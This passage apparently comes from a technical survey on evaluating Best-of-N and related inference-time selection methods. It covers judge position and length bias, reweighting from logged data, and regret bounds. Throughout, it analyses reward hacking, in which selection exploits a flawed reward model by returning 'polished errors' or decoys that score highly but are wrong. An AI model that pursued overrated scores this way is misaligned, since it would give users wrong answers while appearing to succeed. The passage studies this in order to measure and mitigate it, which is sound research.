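Language models used as judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average inconsistency rate of 31% across eight judges of responses that contained advertising, and 24% for the best judge. Judges seem to be even less consistent on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistency rates of 79% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 56% for the much stronger GPT-5.2 on another.

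Some of this inconsistency is random error rather than order bias. A judge that favors neither position but errs at random 14% of the time would also contradict itself on 24% of pairs. But if ties are rare, random errors cannot push the rate above 50%, so the highest figures must reflect a preference for one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) separates the two effects on pairs of summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs and showed a much weaker preference for either position.

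Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the error from position bias. Suppose a judge picks the second response regardless of quality in a quarter of comparisons and is right in the rest. When the judge picks by position, each response wins once and loses once over the two orders, which gives it half credit, so a true regret of 0.10 is measured as 0.075. If the evaluator always put the comparator's response first and the candidate's second, the measured regret would be −0.175.

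The shrinkage varies because judges fall back on position mainly when the responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this pattern with six small judges on two collections of texts. It also found that a judge's rate of inconsistency was a poor guide to how well it ranked the texts overall. Two GPT models changed their verdicts equally often on one collection, but one ranked the texts significantly better. Still, like other judge noise, position bias understates a policy's advantage most when its wins are narrow.

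Swapping the order of responses does not correct a judge's preference for long ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed string of harmless padding to responses in LLMBar, a test set for judges, and tested eight judges on them. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the strongest models, which were from MiniMax. The MiniMax models were also less inconsistent under swapping, at 12% to 15% compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B.

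Even the lower figure could distort the regret estimate. As a rough illustration, suppose length alone decides 13% of verdicts, the candidate's responses are always longer than the opponent's, and the comparator's are the same length as the opponent's. If the true win rates are 0.60 for the comparator and 0.50 for the candidate, the candidate's observed win rate is 0.565, and the estimated regret is 0.035 instead of the true 0.10. Yagubyan's survey of earlier work reports that formatting and bullet-point density also sway judges. Since a candidate may have learned any of these habits in training, the safest remedy is again to have people judge a random subset of each policy's comparisons.

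The interval over prompts also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of judge. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark, and traced 44% of the variance in the estimated safety rate to differences between the judges' averages and another 17% to disagreements about particular responses. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows while the judge's contribution to the error stays the same. Regret is less affected than a single rate, because a lenient judge is lenient to both policies, but the estimate is still biased if the judge favours one policy's style.

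Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Running one judge repeatedly, or adding closely related models, helps less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the accuracy of a majority vote depended more on how correlated the voters' errors were than on the number of voters.

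### When the comparator exists only on paper

Some comparators are defined by formulas and can't be run as models. If the comparator is the reference model restricted to its correct responses, the evaluator can sample from it by drawing responses from the reference model until one matches the answer key. Sampling from the best 2% of responses takes more work, since someone has to draw a few hundred responses to each prompt and rank them by true quality.

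The alternative is to reweight ordinary responses. With w(y) for the ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's, as in the previous section,

comparator's score = E[ w(y) × score of y ], with y drawn from the reference model

Reweighting works for success rates, mean rewards and win rates, but large weights make the estimate imprecise. On a single prompt, n reweighted samples give about the same precision as n/C samples drawn directly from the comparator, where C is the average coverage. The top-2% comparator has C = 50, so 1,000 samples from the reference model give about the same precision as 20 direct samples.

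With right-or-wrong rewards and the comparator that is optimal under a KL penalty, no sampling from the comparator is necessary. If the reference model's success rate on a prompt is p, the comparator's is

p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

The comparator's success rate has to be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. For example, if β is 1 and the reference model always fails one prompt and solves another 80% of the time, the comparator's success rates are 0 and 0.92, an average of 0.46. Putting the reference model's average success rate of 0.4 into the formula would instead give 0.64.

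If neither approach is practical, subtracting the candidate's score from an upper bound on the comparator's score gives an upper bound on the regret. If the comparator gives every response at most C times the probability that the reference model gives it, its win rate against the reference model is at most 1 − 1/(2C), whatever the true rewards are. For C = 50 this bound is 0.99, so a candidate with a win rate of 0.93 has a regret of at most 0.06. By the definition of the E_M-divergence, the comparator's success rate is at most M times the reference model's, plus the E_M-divergence. If the reference model is right 1% of the time and E_20 is 0.01, the comparator is right at most 21% of the time.

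### Evaluating Best-of-N from logged data

Reweighting is also useful for evaluating a candidate that nobody has deployed yet. Suppose a company has a log of prompts, one response to each from its current model, and a record of whether each response solved the user's problem. It wants to know how well Best-of-16 would have done. It can draw more responses and score them with the reward model r̂, but it can't find out whether those responses would have solved the problem. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate Best-of-16's performance from the log.

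Reweighting normally requires the probability of each whole response, which a company using someone else's model often cannot obtain. For Best-of-N the reward model's ranking is enough. Let F be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than the logged one, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different responses never have the same score, the weight is

w_N = (F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻)

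When each particular response is rare, the weight is close to N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of responses that score lower. At N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile of scores gets a weight of 2.9 and a median response gets 0.5. Drawing more responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower provides an estimate of the weight.

The weights alone give a noisy estimate, so Schweisthal and colleagues combine them with a model μ̂ that predicts the true reward of any response. The estimate for each prompt is

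(predicted reward of the response Best-of-N would return) + w_N × (logged reward − predicted reward of the logged response)

The predictions give a first estimate, and the weighted term corrects it. If μ̂ overestimates the rewards of responses that Best-of-N favours, the logged rewards for those responses will tend to be lower than predicted. Those responses also have large weights, so the correction removes the overestimate on average. Estimators of this form are called doubly robust because they are normally correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Here the extra samples give unbiased weights, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

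The GSM8K experiments used three small reference models and two reward models, with 3,973 prompts and one revealed reward per prompt. At N = 256, the average error of the doubly robust estimate was at most 0.008 in all six combinations, while the predictions alone were off by between 0.013 and 0.097. The doubly robust estimate also had much narrower intervals than weights alone, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–90% of the time. The predictions alone had a lower root mean squared error than the doubly robust estimate because they varied so little between runs, but their intervals never contained the true value.

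Best-of-256 nearly always returns a response from the top few per cent, and few logged responses rank that high, so the log of 3,973 prompts is only as informative as about 25 direct observations. Without ties, the average coverage of Best-of-N is N²/(2N − 1), which is about 128 at N = 256, so the coverage calculation gives a similar figure of 3,973/128, or about 31.

The same method can estimate win rates if the log contains pairs of independently drawn responses and records which one a judge preferred. If the opponent is the policy that wrote the second response in each pair, its probabilities cancel and the weight is again w_N, computed for the first response. Any other opponent requires knowing how much more often that opponent writes each second response than the policy that wrote it. The method does not require the Bradley–Terry model, but it would fail if the second response were an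 edited version of the first. Schweisthal and colleagues derive this version but do not test it.

They also use the estimates to choose N. The comparator for the regret of this choice is Best-of-N with the best N on a fixed list. In one simulation with a faulty reward model, the best N is 8, which raises the mean reward by 0.071 relative to a single sample. Always using N = 256 lowers it by 0.388 relative to a single sample, so its regret is 0.459. A cautious rule, which uses a larger N only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero, has an average regret of 0.004.

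The results were less clear-cut on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and the weaker reward model, where the best choice is a single sample. Picking the N with the highest estimate had an average regret of 0.82 percentage points of accuracy and did worse than a single sample in 73% of runs. The cautious rule cut the regret to 0.19 points and did worse than a single sample in 14% of runs, which is still more than the 5% its guarantee allows with enough data. The cautious rule also gains less than it could when the reward model is good. With Gemma-2-2B and the stronger reward model, it gained 20.6 points over a single sample, while always using N = 256 gained 23.7.

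## Judging Best-of-N by expected-reward regret

When every response is right or wrong and the checker never errs, the Best-of-4 calculation from the first section extends to any N. If the reference model solves the problem with probability p,

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the regret against a comparator that is always right is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.02, this is 0.36 at N = 50 and 0.02 at N = 200. No other way of choosing among the same N responses can do better. To bring the regret down to δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p samples, so a regret of 0.01 takes about 230.

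Regret averaged over many prompts falls more slowly, because the hard prompts soon account for nearly all of it. If p is 0.2 on half the prompts and 0.002 on the rest, the average regret at N = 50 is 0.45, whereas putting the average p of 0.1 into the formula gives 0.005. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Bradley Brown and colleagues that the share of problems solved at least once grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

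Increasing N also has diminishing returns when the true reward is continuous. For true rewards that follow a bell curve, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the best of N responses averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The actual average is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 responses and 3.9 for 10,000.

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but Best-of-N still has to select it. With an imperfect reward model, selecting it becomes the main problem.

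### What no selection method can do

Huang and colleagues let a selection method draw N responses from the reference model and look at each one's reward-model score and its probability under the reference model. The method learns nothing else about the true reward, and N is its cost. They measure the quality of the reward model by its squared error on the reference model's responses,

ε² = E[ (r̂(y) − r\*(y))² ], with y drawn from the reference model

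where ε is short for ε_RM. Mistakes on rare responses barely affect this average. If one response in a thousand is a polished error that scores 1 and deserves 0, it adds only 0.001 to the squared error.

Their first result limits every selection method, whatever its N. For any method there is a problem on which the squared error is at most ε², the comparator's average coverage is at most C, and the regret is at least

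¼ √(C·ε²)

(This holds for C from 16 up to the largest coverage that any policy has.)

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reference model writes 50 kinds of response equally often, and the reward model gives all of them a score of 0. One kind has a true reward of 0.071 and the others have a true reward of 0. The squared error is 0.02 × 0.071², or 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. A comparator that always returns the valuable kind has C = 50 and an expected reward of 0.071. Because the scores are all the same, the method can't use them to find the valuable kind, and there is at least one kind it returns no more than one time in 50. If that kind is the valuable one, the regret is at least 0.069, however many responses the method draws.

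### Why more samples first help and then hurt

For Best-of-N itself, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound with two terms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we leave out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

regret ≲ C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term is the regret from drawing too few samples. A method that returns one of N samples from the reference model can make a response at most N times as likely as that model does, so it cannot fully imitate a comparator that makes some responses more than N times as likely.

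The second term is the regret from relying on an imperfect reward model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error on a policy's responses is at most ε√C_π, where C_π is that policy's own average coverage. For Best-of-N, C_π can be as large as order N, so this bound can grow as √N.

The proof compares Best-of-N with an imaginary selector that is given the comparator and approximates it by choosing among the same N samples. The response Best-of-N returns always has a reward-model score at least as high as that of the selector's choice. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than the comparator only if the selector approximates the comparator poorly or the scores are wrong, and the two terms bound these losses.

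The table shows the terms for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| N | Too few samples, C/N | Trusting the scores, √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The terms are equal when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here. Each term is then (C·ε²)^(1/3), or 0.10. The limit for every method is of order √(C·ε²), or 0.03.

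An upper bound might overstate the regret, so Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which Best-of-N does this badly. In the simplest, with N = 100 and ε = 0.01, one response in 200 is a decoy with a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 1. The best response has a true reward of 1 but a slightly lower score. The decoy accounts for only half of the permitted squared error. Best-of-100 draws at least one decoy 39% of the time and then always returns it, so its regret is at least 0.04. For N = 10,000, the decoy can have a true reward of 0 if it appears only once in 20,000 responses, and the regret is then at least 0.39.

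But these are different decoys, and the first can never lower the expected reward by more than 0.1, however large N becomes. The √N growth describes the worst problem for each N, whereas the loss from any one reward model levels off once Best-of-N almost always returns its most overrated response.

A second construction shows that no choice of N can close the gap. Each response is a quarter as likely as the one before it under the reference model but half as likely under the comparator, so the ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's doubles with each response, up to some limit. If the ratio stops growing after the twentieth response, average coverage is about 8, but uniform coverage is about a million. A small sample misses too many of the comparator's rare, valuable responses, and a sample large enough to include them is also large enough to include overrated ones.

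For every N, Best-of-N has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3) on at least one of these problems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants too, that is about 0.046 at ε = 0.01, while the attainable regret is 0.01. If the reward model's ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the attainable regret falls by the same factor, but this worst-case regret falls only by a factor of 100.

Huang and colleagues fix N first and then construct a problem for it, so no formula that sets N from C and ε alone can achieve the best possible guarantee. Someone who can try several values of N on prompts with known answers may still find one that works well for their problem.

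### A more cautious way to select

In Best-of-N, N determines both how many good responses the method samples and how heavily it relies on high scores. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, controls this reliance with a separate parameter, β.

The idea is the one behind the cautious choice between medical treatments in the first section, which was to maximise a lower bound on the true value instead of an estimate. Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's mean reward-model score. Its mean true reward J(π) is at least Ĵ(π) − ε√C_π, by the inequality above. For any positive β, ε√C_π is at most (β/2)C_π + ε²/(2β), so

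J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − (β/2)·C_π − ε²/(2β)

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the right-hand side. This is the same as maximising the mean score minus β times the χ²-divergence from the reference model, in Huang and colleagues' version with the factor of ½. Comparing π̂ with any comparator π\* of average coverage C gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β)

With β = ε/√C, the right-hand side is 2ε√C, which has the same order as the lower bound. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.063.

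This policy has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by

w(y) = max( (r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0 )

where λ is a threshold that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The method samples from an approximation to it:

1. Draw N responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ at which the average weight over the sample is 1.
3. Give each response the weight (r̂ − λ)/β if its score is above λ, and zero otherwise.
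4. Go through a fresh set of responses one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.

If the method accepts none of the responses, it returns one more sample from the reference model. In the experiments, it reused the first set of responses in step 4 and used Best-of-N if it accepted none.

Suppose that 40% of responses to the maths question are correct and the faulty scorer gives them 0.9. Another 0.1% are polished errors, which it scores 1, and it scores all other errors 0. With enough samples, Best-of-N returns each kind of response with the following probabilities.

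| β | Correct | Polished error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 0.2% | 38.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.65. Correct responses get a weight of 2.5 and polished errors get 3.5, so a polished error gains little from its higher score. Polished errors make up 0.3% of the output whether N is a thousand or a million, while Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. For a fixed β, extra samples cannot push the method's performance below its guarantee, a property Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity. Performance may still decline towards the guarantee if it started above it.

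The last two rows of the table show that a badly chosen β brings reward hacking back. In theory, the best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know. The practical advantage over Best-of-N is that a developer only has to tune β and can set N as high as the budget allows.

The method needs about √C/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01 that is about 320, roughly three times as many as Best-of-N needs at its best N. Some of this sampling is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues show that any method with fewer than about 1/ε samples has regret of at least order 1/N on some problem. A KL penalty would require far more samples, because rejection sampling needs at least about as many as the largest multiplier, which at β = 0.1 can reach the 22,000 calculated earlier. The KL penalty can also miss the optimal guarantee at every β.

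### Why right or wrong answers are the exception

Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the comparator's uniform coverage C_∞ is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants left out, it is

regret ≲ exp(−N/C_∞) + √(N·ε²)

The first term now falls exponentially with N, so a smaller N is enough, which keeps the second term smaller. Setting N to about C_∞·ln(1/ε) gives a regret of order √(C_∞·ε²·ln(1/ε)). If C_∞ equals C, this matches the limit for all methods up to the logarithmic factor.

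Both coverages are 1/p when the comparator is the reference model restricted to its correct responses, the most natural comparator on a right-or-wrong task. Here p is the reference model's success rate. With p = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the recommended N is about 230, the same number needed for a regret of 0.01 with a perfect checker. A much larger N gains almost nothing and exposes the choice to more errors in the scores.

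A short argument gives an even better result for rewards of 0 and 1. Call a response badly scored if its score is wrong by at least ½. No more than 4ε² of the reference model's responses can be badly scored, or the squared error would exceed ε². In a batch without any, every correct response scores above ½ and every wrong one below it, so Best-of-N returns a correct response if there is one. Therefore

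failure rate ≤ (1 − p)^N + 4N·ε²

With p = 0.4, ε = 0.01 and N = 12, the failure rate is at most 0.007. With a well-chosen N, this bound shrinks almost in proportion to ε² as the reward model improves, which is faster than the general limit of order ε. The two rates are consistent because the hard problems behind the general limit involve small differences in true reward, such as the 0.071 above, which don't occur in a right-or-wrong task.

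### The experiments could not test the predicted gap

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, and 512 competition problems from MATH. They used five small reference models and four reward models, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew batches of N responses from them, with N up to 8,192.

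The table gives some of the results at N = 8,192. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, so a 10% increase from an accuracy of 50% would give 55%.

| Reference model and task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.61% | 0.87% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | 13.12% | 12.44% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.10% | 4.15% |
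| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | 63.69% | 53.19% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.13% | 10.32% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ARMO-RM | 102.10% | 91.41% |

With the weakest reward model, Best-of-8,192 was often worse than not selecting at all, and the cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, prevented most of that loss. With the strongest reward model, its caution sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. The four tables of results cover 44 combinations. InferenceTimePessimism was the more accurate method in 20 of the 22 with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.

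Gemma-2-2B's responses to one GSM8K prompt suggest why the caution was unnecessary with ARMO-RM. No wrong response scored as high as the best correct one, so Best-of-N can only improve on this prompt as N grows, and a penalty for trusting high scores limits that improvement.

The comparison in the tables also favours InferenceTimePessimism. Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β but kept Best-of-N at 8,192 samples, even where a smaller N would have done better. Sriraman and Block, who reach the opposite conclusion when judging by win rate, read the same experiments as showing that a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly won, because it was more accurate or needed fewer samples. There is good evidence that InferenceTimePessimism is safer at large N, but only weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned Best-of-N.

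The theory predicts this too, since every one of the main tasks has right-or-wrong answers. The gap between ε^(2/3) and ε arises when uniform coverage is much larger than average coverage, and the two coverages are equal for the natural comparator on these tasks. Huang and colleagues make this point and suggest grading whole proofs instead of final answers. They also ran a small trial on 128 AlpacaEval questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It used only five repetitions per question, so the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods. It also scored responses by win rate against the reference model, so even a clear result would not have settled the question about expected reward.

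### Later tests and extensions

A later paper, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), comes closer to testing graded rewards. It repeated the three right-or-wrong tasks with the same four reward models and N up to 1,024, and added AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions for which a separate learned model supplied a numerical "true" reward. In both settings Best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but soon stopped improving, even where the reward model was good enough to support further gains.

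The AlpacaFarm result is evidence that reward hacking does not depend on binary answers. It does not show how the regret of a well-tuned Best-of-N changes with ε. Measuring that would require a series of reward models with known, steadily decreasing errors. The result is also limited because its "true" reward is only another model's estimate.

Hsu and colleagues propose adjusting the caution to each prompt, based on how many responses score close to the maximum. They model the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum score as u^(1/κ). A tenth of responses are within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 2, but only one in 10,000 when κ = 0.5. Their bounds favour the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism when many responses score near the maximum, and exponential weights, which concentrate more strongly on the highest scores, when few do. Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ from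 the highest scores in the sample and chooses weights between these two. In their experiments, it reached a higher peak of true reward than InferenceTimePessimism, and its true reward did not decline at large N.

The theory behind this is less convincing than the results. It compares upper bounds on regret, and the method with the lower bound need not have the lower regret. More seriously, κ depends only on the reward model's scores. A perfect reward model and a badly mistaken one can produce the same set of scores, so nobody can tell from κ whether the top-scoring responses are excellent or overrated. The estimate is also noisy for samples of fewer than about 50 responses, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

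Another response to reward hacking is to keep Best-of-N and tune it better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score must eventually lower the true reward. It introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding a selection method's best parameter setting, and reports that this kind of hedging did significantly better than standard Best-of-N with little extra computation.

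The guarantee also depends on how one measures the reward model's error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret of Best-of-N by a quantity that grows with the reward model's largest error on any response. In the maths example, the largest error is 1 because of the polished errors, and it would still be 1 if they appeared once in a billion responses. The average squared error would then be nearly zero, as would the harm at any practical N, so squared error is more informative when the worst mistakes are very rare. The same paper found that softening Best-of-N, by choosing among the samples at random with exponential weights, can reduce the damage from a weak reward model.

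Two other extensions change the problem itself. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, every response is an independent draw from the reference model. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) allows each draw to depend on earlier ones and bounds how closely the resulting policy can imitate a comparator. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption of a single true reward, so preferences may be cyclic. Its Best-of-Nash method estimates how often each of the N samples would beat each of the others and computes the Nash policy among them. The duality gap is at most of order ε·C_∞, where ε is now the error in the estimated preferences. With an error of 0.01 and a uniform coverage of 50, the bound is 0.5, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is useful only for comparators that stay close to the reference model.

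## Judging Best-of-N by win-rate regret

Multiplying every reward-model score by 10 can greatly change the squared error, but it does not change which response Best-of-N returns, because the highest score in a batch stays the highest. For example, a reward model that scores correct answers to the maths question 1 and wrong answers 0 has a squared error of zero. Multiplying its scores by 10 raises the error to 32.4. The guarantees in the previous section then become useless, even though Best-of-N still returns a correct answer whenever the batch contains one.

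Sriraman and Block therefore judge a reward model only by how it ranks responses. They also use win-rate regret, which likewise depends only on ranking, and reach a more favourable verdict on Best-of-N.

### Pairwise error

Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from the reference model. For any reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is higher than r(y′), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if r(y) is lower. The pairwise error of the reward model is

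ε_pw = E[ |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r\*(y, y′)| ]

A pair counts as a full error if r̂ and r\* pick opposite winners, and as half an error if one of them ties the pair and the other doesn't. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves ε_pw the same. ε_pw also suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons.

The faulty scorer for the maths question gives correct responses a score of 0.9, polished errors 1 and all other errors 0. It ranks the pair wrongly when a polished error is paired with a correct response, which happens in 0.08% of pairs. In another 0.12% of pairs, a polished error is paired with one of the other errors, and the scorer scores the polished error higher although their true rewards are equal. These ties count as half an error, so the pairwise error is 0.0008 + ½ × 0.0012 = 0.0014.

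Sriraman and Block show with two constructions that neither kind of error bounds the other. In one, the reward model is the true reward multiplied by a constant, so the pairwise error is zero but the squared error can be arbitrarily large.

In the other, the reference model writes an excellent response with probability p. Otherwise it writes an ordinary one, with a true reward spread evenly between 0 and ε/2. The reward model's score is the true reward plus or minus ε, and a separate coin toss for each response decides the sign. The squared error is ε². Two ordinary responses differ by at most ε/2 in true reward, so whenever their coin tosses differ, the tosses determine which response scores higher, and that order is wrong half the time. The pairwise error is therefore at least (1 − p)²/4, however small ε is. With p = 0.1 it is at least 0.20.

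Sriraman and Block expect pairwise error to be by far the smaller of the two in practice, because learning accurate reward values from comparisons can take exponentially many of them. They may be right when responses differ clearly in quality, but the tenant's request seems closer to the coin-toss construction. Many possible replies are almost equally good, so a reward model will order them more or less at random, and every such mistake counts in full toward pairwise error.

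### With a perfect reward model

If the reward model orders every response correctly and there are no ties, Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1) against the reference model. Let the comparator be the reference model restricted to the best 1/M of its responses. With probability 1 − 1/M, the opponent's response falls outside this top fraction and loses. Otherwise both responses come from the top fraction, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The comparator's win rate is

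(1 − 1/M) + ½ × (1/M) = 1 − 1/(2M)

which is 0.95 for M = 10.

| N | Win rate of Best-of-N | Regret against the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.041 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.976 | −0.026 |

Best-of-N matches the comparator's win rate at N = 2M − 1 and exceeds it for larger N, because it returns the best of its N samples, while the comparator picks at random from the best tenth of responses. With a perfect reward model, drawing more samples always raises the expected win rate.

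### The upper bound in three steps

For an imperfect reward model, the proof changes one thing at a time and limits how much win rate each change can cost.

1. Cap the comparator. Replace π\* with the closest policy that gives no response more than M times its reference probability. This costs at most the E_M-divergence.
2. Imitate the capped comparator. The imaginary selector from the previous section, which knows the comparator, goes through the N samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to how much the capped comparator favours it. An accepted response has exactly the capped comparator's distribution. The selector accepts each sample with an average probability of 1/M, so it rarely rejects them all, and this failure costs at most ½e^(−N/M). By the reward model's own ranking, Best-of-N again does at least as well as the selector.
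3. Pay for the reward model's errors. The imitation step compares win rates according to r̂, but the regret depends on r\*. Switching from one to the other changes a policy's win rate by at most the share of its games on which they disagree. The capped comparator gives any response at most M times its reference probability, so this share is at most M·ε_pw. For Best-of-N it is at most N·ε_pw.

Adding up the costs gives

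regret ≤ E_M + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½e^(−N/M)

for any cap M. The table shows the bound for a comparator that never exceeds 10 times the reference probability, so that E_M is zero at M = 10, and a pairwise error of 0.001.

| N | Reward-model errors, (M + N)·ε_pw | Too few samples, ½e^(−N/M) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| 39 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
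| 1,000 | 1.010 | 0.000 | 1.010 |

The best N is about 39. At N = 1,000 the bound is useless, because win-rate regret can never exceed 1. So reward hacking is still possible when the score is a win rate.

With a perfect reward model, 19 samples were enough to match the best tenth. The count rises to 39 because the bound also has to cover true rewards with ties. Suppose the best tenth of responses all have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A method whose N samples include none of the best tenth can only return a response with reward 0, so any method's regret is at least ½(1 − 1/M)^N, even with a perfect reward model. At M = 10, reducing this lower bound to 0.01 takes 38 samples, and the term for too few samples in the Best-of-N bound requires 40. Sriraman and Block conclude that no method can manage with substantially fewer samples than Best-of-N in the worst case.

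On the maths question, a natural comparator is the reference model restricted to its correct responses, which has M = 2.5. With the faulty scorer's pairwise error of 0.0014, the bound on win-rate regret is lowest at N = 12, where it is 0.024. The actual regret there is 0.007, because Best-of-12 is right 98.6% of the time.

### Why the verdict on Best-of-N changes

In the hard problems for expected reward, a small overestimate can reduce the reward by much more than it adds to the squared error. The decoy has a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 1, so the squared error of its score is only 0.01, but the reward falls by 0.1 whenever Best-of-N returns it instead of a perfect response.

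No such reduction applies to pairwise error. Suppose a decoy is truly better than 97% of the reference model's responses, but the reward model ranks it above all of them. The reward model is then wrong about 3% of the decoy's comparisons, and returning the decoy instead of the best response lowers the win rate by the same amount, 0.03.

This is why errors add at most N·ε_pw to Best-of-N's win-rate regret, while the corresponding term for expected reward was √(N·ε²), with ε² the squared error. If the comparator's average coverage is C, then E_M is at most C/M. Balancing this against the error term gives a regret of order √(C·ε_pw), up to a logarithmic factor. With C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.0001, that is about 0.03. This bound has the same form as the limit √(C·ε²) for expected reward, which Best-of-N cannot reach in general. Sriraman and Block note the resemblance but call it at least partly cosmetic,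 since the two formulas involve different errors and different regrets.

### How accurate the reward model has to be

A single sample from the reference model has a win rate of 0.5, so its regret against the best tenth is 0.45. The bound for Best-of-N falls below 0.45 only if the pairwise error is less than about 0.014, so the theorem guarantees that Best-of-N beats a single sample only if the reward model orders more than about 98.6% of random pairs correctly. At a pairwise error of 0.2, the bound exceeds 2 for every N.

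Reported accuracies are much lower. Pukdee and colleagues measured 74% and 78% in 2026, which correspond to errors of 0.26 and 0.22. Those were simple reward models, so a commercial one may well do better. The measured errors are also not exactly ε_pw, because the test labels must contain mistakes. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would appear only 90% accurate. But the labels would have to be very noisy for a true error of 0.014 to be measured as 0.22.

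Best-of-N can still work well with a pairwise error of 0.2, depending on where the errors are, as two invented cases show.

In the first case, the true rewards and the scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.81 between them. This gives a pairwise error of 0.2, mostly on pairs of similar quality. Best-of-40 then wins about 92% of its comparisons with the reference model, and more samples raise that figure. In the second case, the worst 11% of responses have the highest scores, and the reward model makes no other mistakes. This also gives a pairwise error of 0.2, but Best-of-40 returns one of those responses 99% of the time and wins only about 10% of its comparisons.

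The theorem has to cover the second case, so it gives no guarantee at ε_pw = 0.2. If Best-of-N succeeds with real reward models, the more likely reason is that their errors resemble those in the first case. Sriraman and Block say their result partly explains the method's practical success, but it explains little at the accuracies above. Pairwise accuracy measured on random pairs also does not show whether the errors are among the highest scores.

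### What "optimal" means

The claim that Best-of-N is optimal rests on a lower bound for every method that selects among samples. For any such method and any ε below ½, there is a problem with a pairwise error of at most ε on which the regret is at least

⅙ × the smallest value of M·ε + E_M over all caps M

(The theorem assumes that no single response has a positive probability, a reasonable idealisation for long texts.)

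The construction gives every response a score of 0. For any method, at least half of the reference model's probability lies on responses that the method returns at most twice as often as the reference model does. The true reward is 1 on a small set A of these responses and 0 elsewhere. The pairwise error is then less than the probability of A, because almost every pair of responses ties under both the score and the true reward. The comparator is chosen to favour A.

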